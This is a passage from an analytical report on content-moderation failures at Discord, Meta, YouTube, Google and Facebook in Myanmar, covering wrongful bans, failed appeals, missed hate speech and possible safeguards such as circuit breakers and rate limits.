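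When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, but each successful appeal restored only one copy. The cartoon's entry stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. Some users also received strikes or lost features, and Meta reversed these penalties only after the Board took up the case.

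Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but did not allow its publication, saying that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If one affected user in ten appealed, there were about 2,150 removals, and if one in a hundred did, there were about 21,500.

The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team at around the time the user's comment was removed. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case. Meta therefore needed either a person responsible for acting on the alert or a rule that suspended the cartoon's entry until someone did.

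The Board asked Meta to publish how often it puts permitted content into these banks, broken down by policy. Meta declined, arguing in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that such figures would be confusing out of context because a later stage of moderation may correct earlier errors. This is a reasonable objection to using the figures to measure the whole system, but a weak reason not to publish them, because in this case the later stage corrected the copies without correcting the source of the errors.

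### Punishment through a linked account

To stop banned users from returning, platforms look for other accounts that belong to the same person. The owner of a terminated YouTube channel may not use, possess or create any other channel, and YouTube closes related channels when it finds them. Platforms can therefore penalize an account that has broken no rule itself.

In November 2025 the technology YouTuber Enderman, who had more than 350,000 subscribers, lost a secondary channel called "Andrew". In an email that PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes, YouTube said the channel was linked to one it had terminated for three or more copyright strikes. The other channel had a Japanese name, and Enderman denied any connection with it. YouTube also warned that it would terminate Enderman's main channel unless it reinstated the linked one. Enderman posted a farewell video, and the main channel soon disappeared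 too.

YouTube's system seems to have wrongly linked Enderman's channel "Andrew" to a stranger's channel and banned it. The system then treated that ban as proof that the owner was an offender, and because Enderman also owned a much larger main channel, it banned that one too. Bennett (2025) explains in *YouTube responds to mass channel bans and moderation concerns* that YouTube typically issues a series of strikes before banning a channel, but Enderman lost both channels because of someone else's strikes. The remedy described in the email also depended on what happened to the stranger's channel.

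By November 5 YouTube had restored Enderman's main channel, and other creators who had complained of links to the same Japanese channel said theirs were back too. Publicity helped expose the problem, since some viewers were watching the farewell video when the channel vanished. Search Engine Journal notes that public complaints on X can work as a parallel appeal route, citing a true-crime channel that YouTube restored after its owner tagged the company. A creator with few subscribers would probably have had more trouble attracting attention.

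YouTube replied to the wider complaints on November 13. PPC Land reports that YouTube staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned, upheld the vast majority of terminations and overturned a handful. Many of the upheld cases involved mass uploads of copied or automatically generated videos, so not every complaint should be counted as an error. YouTube said that it uses both automation and people to find related channels, and that its systems had no bugs or known issues.

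That denial is hard to reconcile with the restoration of the channels. YouTube may have meant that it had already fixed the fault, or that a system working as designed had wrongly linked some channels. The second would be more worrying, because the system would keep making such mistakes. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* notes that it isn't clear how YouTube decides that two channels are connected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

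Links also have a base-rate problem. If software compared each terminated channel with a million others and made a false link in only one comparison in a million, it would still link an average of one innocent channel to every channel terminated. A shared device or address may be a good reason to look more closely at two accounts, but among so many comparisons it can easily be a coincidence.

A correctly identified link between accounts can also lead to an excessive penalty. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube banned a creator with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment the creator had written from a different account at age 13. YouTube apologised and called the ban a mistake. The link was real, so better software for detecting links would not have prevented the ban. The policy should have taken into account how serious the original offence was and how long ago it happened.

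### A father reported to the police

Some penalties extend beyond the platform. When Discord confirms that a user tried to share child abuse imagery, it permanently bans the user and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that works with law enforcement. In the 2026 incident, staff review came too late to prevent the bans. It should still have prevented reports, because Discord says it reports users only after staff confirm a match. Discord has not said whether it reported any of the 8,400 users. The forum user donn worried that under proposed European Union scanning rules, a false match like the ones on grids would lead to a report to the police.

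In August 2022, Kashmir Hill described in *The New York Times* a case in which a report went wrong even with a person involved. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The father's phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Two days after taking them, he lost access to his whole Google account, including email, contacts and a phone number. Google also reported the case to NCMEC, as American law requires when companies find apparent child abuse material, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation.

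The photographs were new, so they could not have matched a database of known abuse images, though people often describe the case as a false match. A classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images flagged them, and a human reviewer at Google confirmed the flag. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that they had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father said this sounded like a private family moment. The reviewer could see the images but not the message from the nurse or the doctor's diagnosis, and Google did not ask for an explanation before closing the account.

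The police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact the father, but the father's phone number and email address had stopped working when Google closed his account. The father learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021 and sent Google the police report in another appeal. Google still refused to restore the account.

Google may have been right to report the images to the police. Abusers can also claim a medical reason, and an investigator can check that claim far better than a reviewer who has only the pictures. Keeping the account closed after the investigator had checked is harder to defend. A company that relies on the police to investigate its suspicions should also have a way to accept their conclusion when they find no wrongdoing.

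### Which safeguards would have worked

People often suggest four safeguards after incidents like these: starting with a reversible penalty, limiting the number of bans per hour, letting unconfirmed penalties expire, and raising an alarm when an unusual share of decisions is reversed. The table shows whether each would have helped in the four incidents.

| Safeguard | Discord | Colombian cartoon | YouTube links | Google's report |
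|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible first action | Planned, but the bug replaced it | Would have limited the harm from strikes | Yes, if YouTube froze a channel and asked its owner about the link | Yes for the account, no for the police report |
| Limit on bans per hour | Only with a separate limit for unreviewed bans | Only if it counted removals for each bank entry | Only if it counted closures for each original offender | No |
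| Expiry of unconfirmed penalties | Yes, if it did not depend on the faulty code | Yes, if it also covered new bank entries | Yes, unless someone wrongly confirmed the link | No, because a person had confirmed the flag |
| Alarm on reversals | Yes, if it covered decisions by reviewers | An alarm went off, but nobody acted in time | Perhaps, if it grouped cases by original offender | No, because Google reversed nothing |

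A reversible action protects people only if the reversal works. Discord's first step and the ban that replaced it were both supposed to be easy to undo, but the step that should have undone the ban was broken. A platform can test the whole sequence with its own account. Every hour, the test account uploads an image known to cause a false match, a reviewer clears the account, and the software checks that it can post again. Such a test would probably have exposed Discord's bug on its first day. A simpler check is to search for accounts that remain banned after staff have cleared them, since there should never be any.

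If bans had expired after 72 hours unless a person confirmed them, innocent users would have lost access for three days instead of up to two months, even if nobody had found the bug. The platform should store the end date with the ban and check it at each login, because a separate program for lifting expired bans could fail as Discord's did. However, real offenders would regain access whenever reviewers fell behind. For suspected child abuse material, the platform could end the ban but keep blocking uploads until someone has reviewed the case.

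#### Limits on speed

Hourly limits on bans are better suited to sudden faults. In October 2024 YouTube mistakenly removed channels for spam over a few hours, including those of people who had never uploaded a video, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube fixes accidental account bans and channel removals*. It soon reinstated all the channels. Suppose a platform normally bans 1,000 accounts an hour, and a fault raises this to 20,000 for four hours. A limit of 2,000 an hour would reduce the total from 80,000 bans to 8,000. A real spam attack could cause the same jump, so the platform should stop the other flagged accounts from posting while it investigates.

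Such a limit would have missed Discord's bug, which caused only about five to ten wrongful bans an hour, far fewer than any platform-wide limit would have to allow. But Discord's system was designed not to ban anyone for an unreviewed similarity match, so a separate limit on such bans could have been set at zero, and the first wrongful ban would have triggered it.

Limits by cause would also have suited the other two automated failures. If one new bank entry removes hundreds of old posts in a day, or one channel's termination leads to a dozen others, the platform can pause that entry or set of links without slowing the rest of its enforcement. It could also require a person to confirm the first link before one penalty by association leads to another. Under that rule, Enderman would have lost "Andrew" but kept the main channel.

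#### Alarms that somebody has to answer

An alarm on reversals can work with few cases if it groups them by the bank entry that caused them. Suppose a third of all appeals normally succeed. If appeals are independent, the chance that the first five against one entry all succeed is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. For the first ten, it is about one in 59,000. Among a million entries with ten appeals each, that would produce about 17 false alarms, and someone would only have to look at 17 images again. Meta had 210 successful appeals against the Colombian cartoon, but perhaps ten would have been enough to trigger such an alarm.

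If the platform looked only at its overall reversal rate, it would miss these appeals among the millions of others. A possible fault would be hard to see in YouTube's overall rate too, because the company upheld the vast majority of the terminations it reviewed in November 2025. Yet several of the creators who got their channels back had all complained of a link to the same Japanese channel.

Meta's alarm failed because it only sent a message. In its reply to the Board, last updated in June 2023, the company described an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams already used and more were expected to adopt. After a small number of successful appeals, and if a reasonable share of appeals succeed, it pauses a group of matched content until someone reviews the content again. Harmless images can then go into an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies from removal. For some established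 banks, Meta said it picks out entries with many appeals for possible review within 48 hours. It did not promise a single deadline for all banks, because their purposes differ.

The circuit breaker would have worked for the cartoon because users could appeal its removal and usually won. It can't work if appeals are as unreliable as the original decisions. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a post about a strike at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza in 2023, after Meta had temporarily lowered its removal thresholds for content from the region. Software removed the post, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, without human review. If Meta had handled every such appeal this way, its reversal rate would have been close to zero, and an alarm based on that rate would not have gone off however many posts were wrongly removed.

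## Account bans and appeals at Meta in 2025 and 2026

Meta's circuit breaker depends on appeals that work. Since mid-2025, many people who have lost Facebook and Instagram accounts have said that the appeals process failed them. Meta publishes little about bans, and the best description of its system comes from the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, the Board's first on the closure of an account.

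### Two routes to a ban

Meta can disable an account because its owner has collected too many strikes, or because of a single violation that it considers egregious.

Strikes on both platforms expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025). For most violations, Meta adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, though the limit is four years for more severe violations. If Meta removes several posts at once without sending a separate notice for each, it may count them as one strike. These rules reduce two problems in the earlier strike calculations, where old strikes never expired and one mistake could count five times.

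First-time offenders can also remove a strike for some violations by completing a short online lesson, and Meta reports that millions of users have done so. The notice offers the lesson as an alternative to an appeal. Someone whose post broke no rule may take the lesson because it reliably clears the strike, in which case Meta never learns of its mistake.

On Facebook, the first strike usually brings a warning, and the next five can temporarily restrict some features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks posting and commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and later strikes for 30. Meta last updated these penalties in November 2024. It doesn't publish how many strikes lead it to disable an account, although the Board learned that standard and severe strikes have separate thresholds.

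Meta's public rules also conflict with each other. According to *Disabling accounts* (2025), after five strikes a user may face 30-day restrictions or lose the account, but Meta's schedule of escalating penalties reaches 30 days only at ten strikes. A Facebook user with six strikes therefore can't tell whether the next violation will bring a one-day posting restriction or a permanent ban.

The second route covers child sexual exploitation, credible threats of violence, human exploitation and some drug offences. Meta decides these bans case by case, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board found this so open-ended that two reviewers could reach different outcomes from the same facts. It also objected that Meta has no penalty for such violations between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban. It suggested a long but temporary suspension when there are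 mitigating circumstances.

Meta may also disable an account because its owner liked or saved forbidden material, or belonged to a group that Meta removed for a severe violation, so a person can lose an account without posting anything. A like is weak evidence of intent, and some users told the Board that Meta had banned them for interacting with content that Meta had left up.

### Instagram's missing steps

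Meta counts strikes on Instagram as it does on Facebook, but Facebook's blocks on posting don't apply there. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but stops them from broadcasting live, for longer if the violation is more severe or the account has a worse record. It can also stop recommending an account. But only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of those never do, so a small account may go from warnings to a permanent ban without any penalty its owner would notice.

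The Board's decision includes no explanation from Meta for this gap. Instagram users can learn from Meta's public rules that Facebook's ladder doesn't apply to them, but not which penalties do. SMEX made the same complaint. The Board proposed a read-only period for people who had posted abuse. They could look at Instagram but not post, so the penalty would at least restrict the behaviour that caused it.

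#### Ten restrictions and two threats

The Board's case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, shows how little the live-broadcasting penalty can achieve. Meta restricted the account ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but only from broadcasting live. Those seven restrictions lasted 210 days in total if none overlapped, and the owner could still post throughout.

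His posts included two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had acted quickly on two of his other posts, one with an anti-gay slur and one showing an apparent sex act on public transport. Meta may have missed the threats because recognising them meant interpreting a picture, whereas the slur is on its list of forbidden words. The Board doesn't establish how Meta found or missed each post.

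The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that called her a "whore" and added a strike. They found the two threats only after her second complaint, and then permanently disabled the account and others belonging to the same person. The account had been close to the strike threshold but had not reached it.

The Board agreed with the ban because the images were credible threats to her life. It criticised Meta for leaving her at "intolerable risk" and for requiring personal contacts that most victims don't have. It also said that faster enforcement would have given the account holder more chances to change. He had ignored ten restrictions, though they had hardly inconvenienced him.

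Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that Meta referred the case because it was difficult and involved a conflict between safety and free expression. Because Meta chose the case and the threats were clear, the decision provides a good deal of information about the penalties, but not about how often Meta bans innocent people.

### Disputed bans

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a reason they understood. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The Board treated these comments as a sign of widespread distress and did not investigate the individual bans.

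Petition signatures and the total number of disabled accounts are also poor measures of how many people were wrongly banned. An online petition against wrongful bans had about 25,500 signatures in early July 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), and a petition on the same issue later passed 66,000. But signers may not have lost an account, or may have deserved their bans. Board member Michael McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason. That total presumably includes vast numbers of fake accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people are affected.

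#### Mistakes that Meta admitted

Individual cases provide firmer evidence. In at least four, Meta accused someone of child exploitation and later admitted that it was wrong.

PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) describes a 19-year-old in Kansas who got most of his work through Instagram. Meta rejected his appeal, then restored the account after a television station reached a person at the company. SmarterArticles relays a similar case from Australia, where a beautician lost a business account after posting a video of herself with her daughter. Meta refused her appeal and apologised only after ABC News contacted the company.

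Meta told the family of a Maryland girl whose account featured her dogs, "We got this wrong" (CBS News, *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*). This admission also came after reporters had become involved. A children's entertainer in Cleveland waited more than 100 days for her accounts (News 5 Cleveland, *'Nothing you can do!' Woman suing Meta loses in court*).

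In the Kansas and Australian cases, Meta wrongly banned the accounts and then wrongly rejected the appeals, though reporters tend to hear from people whose appeals failed.

#### Accounts restored without an explanation

Some appeals succeed. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, describes a mother near Chicago who regained her accounts through the ordinary process in three days. Meta had first disabled an account that promoted her son's soccer team, then closed others linked to it. Meta later disabled her accounts again, and she won a second appeal. As with the Colombian cartoon, the first successful appeal seems to have reversed the penalty without fixing what caused it.

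A Chicago photographer appealed without success from October 2025 until January 2026, when Meta restored his accounts after Knowles asked about them. WMAR-2 News reports that a tutor and a college student in the Baltimore area also got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta. A restored account is good evidence that the ban was a mistake, but it is weaker evidence than an admission, because a company may also restore an account to avoid bad publicity.

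#### Claims that nobody has confirmed

In September 2026, Meta banned a Toronto woman's 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. She suspects a hacker was involved because she found a record of suspicious login attempts. SmarterArticles, citing Canadian news reports, notes that Meta hasn't said publicly which rule it thinks she broke, so nobody outside the company can judge the ban. A Maryland high-school student's case was also unresolved when CBS News reported it.

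Hacking is a particular problem because the software may correctly identify a банned post but punish the account's owner for what a hacker posted. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that included the organiser of a Juneteenth group in New York. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, and restored them only when the newspaper intervened. Meta would have had to check who controlled the accounts at the time, using evidence such as a new location or a changed password, because a better image classifier would not have helped her. It already uses such signals to stop some takeovers.

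#### What Meta says about the wave

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups. A month later the company said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in incorrect enforcement (Ozebek, 2025, *Meta responds to ABC7 after users complain of disabled accounts*). Users complained of disabled accounts around the time that Meta removed about 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour. The timing makes a connection plausible, but no source establishes one.

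A Meta spokesman later said that the company's older tools, not its newer AI systems, had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence of how well or badly the new systems work.

### The case for removing accounts at once

Meta's main argument for swift bans is that a delay can expose a child to abuse. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) reports that the company automatically removed more than 4 million suspicious accounts in 2025, along with 36 million pieces of content. In the last quarter of that year, Meta sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation. Over 660,000 of them involved inappropriate interactions with children, including cases where an adult solicited images or a child appeared to be in imminent danger. A warning followed by a one-day restriction would be inadequate for an adult who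 is trying to meet a child.

Meta says the 4 million accounts showed "potentially suspicious activity", which is a lower standard than a confirmed offence. If 99% of those removals were correct, 40,000 would still be wrong, so Meta could have a low error rate and still receive many valid complaints.

False alarms can also harm children, because investigators who spend time on harmless family photographs have less time to pursue abusers. According to published reports cited by CBS News, an abuse investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that AI-generated reports from Meta were swamping investigators with false claims.

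The need for speed justifies suspending an account immediately, but not deleting its data. Yet Meta's notice to several users said, "All your information will be permanently deleted", and that they couldn't request another review. Meta could keep the account closed but preserve its contents, which would protect children equally well and keep evidence for the police if the suspicion proved correct.

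### How appeals work, and who decides them

A banned user who tries to log in sees a message that the account is disabled. Meta also tells the user whether they can request another review. If they can, they appeal online, and a rejection may be final.

Meta committed in March 2026 to let people make the final decision on these appeals. In an announcement that month, Meta (2026) promised only that people would "continue to play a key role" in them. Constantin instead reports that Meta said it would give AI more power to handle appeals, then laid off thousands of employees, including some who handled them.

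Users who believe that software rejected their appeals usually point to how quickly the reply came. A Chicago teacher quoted in CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* had his appeal rejected within minutes, and many people described similar experiences to the Board. A quick reply suggests automation but doesn't prove it, because a human reviewer can glance at a case and reject it in less than a minute. Meta's software did reject an appeal by itself in the al-Shifa case described earlier, but that appeal concerned a single post. Meta could settle the question for accounts by publishing how many account appeals people reviewed and how long each took.

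#### A second opinion from the same software

The Board argues that an appeal is ineffective if Meta puts the same information through the same automated process. Suppose a model wrongly bans 1,000 people and they all appeal. A second model that repeats 95% of the first one's mistakes would restore 50 accounts. A human reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of these appeals would restore 900.

A second review also needs new information. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and suggests labels such as "it's satire" that would point the reviewer to a possible exception. An explanation is most useful when the decisive fact isn't in the post, for example that the child in a video is the user's own daughter. Users need to know what they are accused of to write a useful explanation, so the Board also asks platforms to name the rule, disclose the role of automation and keep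 this record available after the ban.

The Board's only request on human review is that platforms prioritize "edge cases", especially after bans for a single violation. This could fail if software decides which cases are edge cases, because no person would see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A safer rule would give everyone banned for a single violation one human review on request.

Reviewing appeals need not be prohibitively expensive. If a tenth of the owners of those 4 million suspicious accounts appealed and each review took ten minutes, Meta would need roughly 40 full-time reviewers to do about 67,000 hours of work a year. If all of them appealed, it would need about 390. The real number would be higher, because reviewers would need many languages and some cases would take far longer.

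#### The support assistant

In March 2026 Meta began a worldwide rollout of an AI support assistant that typically answers in under five seconds. It can reset passwords, change settings, explain why Meta removed a post, list appeal options and track what happens next. Meta's list of the assistant's abilities doesn't include overturning a ban. The company says that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but resetting a password is much easier than helping someone whom Meta has accused of a crime.

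Paying for support hasn't reliably helped either. The Toronto woman bought a Meta Verified subscription for US$14.99 to try to reach a person. According to SmarterArticles, she got another chatbot, which closed her request because she had reached her "limit of support interactions". Some commenters told the Board that they opened new accounts to buy the subscription, and that Meta then disabled those accounts for breaking its rule against returning after a ban.

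Giving the assistant more power would also be risky, because an assistant that can restore an account to its owner may also give it to a thief who tells a convincing story. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Meta could let the assistant collect evidence and preserve the account's data, and have a person check the owner's identity before deciding whether to restore the account.

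### Responses from Meta, regulators and courts

Meta does not appear to have published a formal response to the Board's principles by early December 2026. At the end of June, WMAR-2 News reported that the company had not yet responded and had 60 days to do so, but that deadline applies to formal recommendations. The Board made none because the case was a pilot, though it expects to make some in later account cases. The Board currently cannot hear appeals from people who have lost accounts.

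In December 2025, before the decision, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts to make sure that they still qualified for removal and that it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer exist. These reviews could help people banned under a rule Meta has since abandoned, but they offer less to someone wrongly accused under a rule that still applies, unless Meta also re-examines the evidence.

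The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable by each route. In reply to an earlier recommendation, Meta said its reports to European regulators already include data on account restrictions and the reasons for them, and that it considered the matter complete. Those figures cover only EU member states, so they don't show how many accounts Meta disables by each route in the rest of the world.

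#### Regulators

In July 2025 the Korea Communications Commission asked Meta for a written explanation of the bans, and Meta's Korean office apologised for the frustration, according to The Korea Herald, as cited by SmarterArticles.

In preliminary findings in October 2025, the European Commission said Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed with its decisions. Meta denied breaching the Digital Services Act, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). On November 30, 2026, the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. Users will get a text box to explain their appeal and can attach up to three supporting files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has four months to introduce these changes.

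The Commission closed this part of its investigation without a fine. Meta said the changes followed constructive discussions and would give EU users more detailed appeal options, according to Fakti's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*.

A nurse's message or a record of a hacked login could now reach whoever decides the appeal, but it will help only if a person reads it. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act already forbids platforms from deciding such complaints solely by automated means, but a reviewer who approves the software's decision after a few seconds might comply with the wording of that rule without correcting many mistakes. The commitments also apply only in the EU, so the American and Canadian users in these cases would not benefit.

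#### Courts

American courts have given banned users little help. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the influencer Andrew Tate and his brother over the removal of their Instagram accounts. IBTimes UK's *Court Junks Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026) explains that Section 230, a law that limits platforms' liability for moderation decisions, protected Meta. The brothers also failed to identify any contract term that promised notice or an appeal before a ban.

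The Cleveland entertainer had a more sympathetic case because Meta had admitted its mistake, but she also lost her claim, which was for $3,500. The magistrate held that Meta has the rights of a publisher. Meta's lawyer relied on the company's terms, which say that it provides the service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that it will always work perfectly.

Users still sue Meta in small claims court. PetaPixel notes that legal action appears to have helped some of them regain their accounts. Even a claim that is unlikely to win damages may be worth filing if it makes someone at Meta review the ban.

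## Harm that was missed, and false reports used against users

Threats that a platform misses may never be counted, whereas users who lose their accounts can complain. Meta found two threatening images of a journalist on Instagram only because she knew people at the company. A platform is more likely to miss threats in a language that few of its reviewers know and none of its software was trained on.

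### Facebook in Myanmar

By early 2018, some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had fled Myanmar amid a military crackdown. A United Nations investigator said Facebook had been used to incite violence against them. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in the country.

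Facebook relied heavily on users to report hate speech, but its reporting form was at first in English. Later, over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a way of displaying Burmese that is incompatible with the global standard, so their owners couldn't properly read Facebook's instructions. In *Update on Myanmar*, Su (2018) gave this as one reason Facebook received few reports in Burmese, and admitted that the company had been "too slow" to act.

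Facebook's software also had trouble with Burmese. Its translation feature turned a call to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow. The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but an official told Reuters that the way Burmese fonts often appeared on screen made slurs hard for its systems to identify. In August 2018, Reuters and a human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 examples of anti-Muslim abuse still on Facebook, some of them six years old.

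Facebook then hired more reviewers and had 99 by November 2018. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* reports that Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech in Myanmar rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. This rate excludes hate speech that Facebook never found.

UN investigators later studied 43 Facebook pages that had carried thousands of hateful posts in the second half of 2017. They concluded, in an analysis reproduced by Progressive Voice, that the pages formed a single network tied to the military. Facebook removed all 43 in August 2018, 37 of them for misrepresenting who ran them. A better Burmese classifier could have caught many of the posts, but exposing the network required judging how the pages were run.

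### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Meta commissioned a report from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) after the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine. The 2022 report found that during the violence of May 2021, Meta removed posts it should have kept and kept posts it should have removed, in both Arabic and Hebrew.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
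|---|---|---|
| Main error | More wrongful removals per user | More violations left up |
| Opposite error | Incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas stayed up | Meta wrongly removed posts and restricted accounts |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Reviewers | Posts may not have reached someone who knew the dialect | Meta had lost Hebrew speakers in the preceding weeks |

Meta's software also detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to the missing Hebrew classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which incorporate legal obligations. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, but left Meta to investigate.

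A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury document that named the Al Aqsa Brigade and mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta hid the hashtag from search results, though Facebook and Instagram users also used it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers. People whose posts were wrongly removed also got strikes that made their accounts or posts harder to find, and the strikes remained for anyone who didn't appeal. For a journalist covering the fighting, a month of reduced reach could be more harmful than losing the post.

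In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. The causes BSR identified are mostly gaps in staffing, software and oversight, which could lead to the same removals, and no less harm to the people affected, without any intent to censor.

By its own count, Meta had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations by mid-2025, including four it was already carrying out before the review. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. The company has also dropped the idea of tracking how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources.

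### How a language falls behind

The problem usually starts with the training examples. A classifier that has seen few posts in a dialect may not recognise its slurs, or may mistake ordinary words for them. The examples can also be mislabelled. Research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by EFF, found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili had inconsistent and inaccurate labels, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages.

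If none of a platform's reviewers know the dialect, nobody corrects the classifier's mistakes, and the reviewers' own mistakes may become labels for the next model. Without a classifier, the platform has to wait for user reports, which were scarce in Burmese.

One response is to train a single model on many languages so that it can apply what it learns from English to languages with less data. Some participants in *Think Outside the Data* (2025) advised against using such models for moderation, saying they miss the linguistic context of different language families. Multilingual laboratory tests can't show whether these participants are right, because the test items differ in difficulty from one language to the next.

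Moderation that relies on users instead of software also works less well in some languages. X shows a community note, a correction written by users, only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language community may have too few raters to meet this requirement, even if they represent the full range of opinion.

### Chosen crises and an ordinary day

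Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar tested how Facebook handles hate speech in Myanmar. Its report, *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), describes 232 posts that the group judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. The group watched each post for a month, reported those still online and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

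After a month, 132 posts had disappeared. Facebook removed three of the remaining 100 after a report and another 13 after an appeal, which left 84 online, or 36% of the original sample. Most unsuccessful reports failed exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most unsuccessful appeals failed after exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. Facebook may have been closing old cases without looking at them, although Human Rights Myanmar notes that batch processing could also explain the timing.

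The 57% of sampled posts that disappeared in the first month isn't a removal rate for hate speech in Burmese. The group found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so it would have missed any that Facebook deleted within minutes. It also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the sample. Some users may have deleted their own posts, and without a comparison group of harmless posts, we can't tell how many would have disappeared without moderation.

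*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* avoids most of these problems because it uses a random sample of all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled tweets in eight languages. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, but hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than harmless ones. Being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 percentage points, while being hateful barely raised it once the researchers controlled for other differences. Twitter therefore seems to have been able to remove tweets on a large scale but to have done so mainly for other violations.

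Investigations of a crisis can reveal causes that a random sample would miss, such as the lack of a Hebrew classifier. They can't be used to estimate the error rate in an ordinary week, because investigators choose the place and time after something has gone wrong. BSR had no data on how common violations were in Israel and Palestine, so it couldn't say how many posts Meta should have removed.

A random sample has the opposite weakness, because it contains few harmful posts. The 240,000 tweets used to study removals by language included only 706 hateful ones, of which 60 were violent. The study could reliably detect differences between languages only if they were at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. A sample from a quiet day also reveals little about what happens when the number of cases rises tenfold.

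### Reports as a weapon

Platforms seldom publish how they rank the posts waiting for review. A simple system might multiply the estimated probability that a post breaks the rules by the number of people expected to see it, and raise that estimate with every report.

Suppose software gives a harmless post a 1% chance of being a violation (odds of 1 to 99), and people are three times as likely to report a violation as a permitted post. Each independent report then triples the odds. Five reports raise the probability to 243 / (243 + 99), or 71%. If the post has 10,000 expected viewers, its priority rises from 100 to about 7,100. That puts it ahead of a real threat with a 90% probability and 1,000 expected viewers, which has a priority of 900. Seven reports raise the probability to 96%, enough for automatic removal in the chess club example.

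The calculation goes wrong if the reports aren't independent. Seven people who agreed in a group chat to report the same post provide at most about as much information as one person, so the probability should be around 3%. An organised group gains power because the system counts its coordinated reports as independent. The same system gives little protection to people who can't easily report, as in Myanmar.

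Reporting campaigns can get a harmless user banned even if a person makes every decision. Suppose a group reports 200 harmless posts by one user, and reviewers wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts. The user would receive four wrongful strikes on average. If five strikes bring a ban and the errors are independent, the user has a 37% chance of losing the account.

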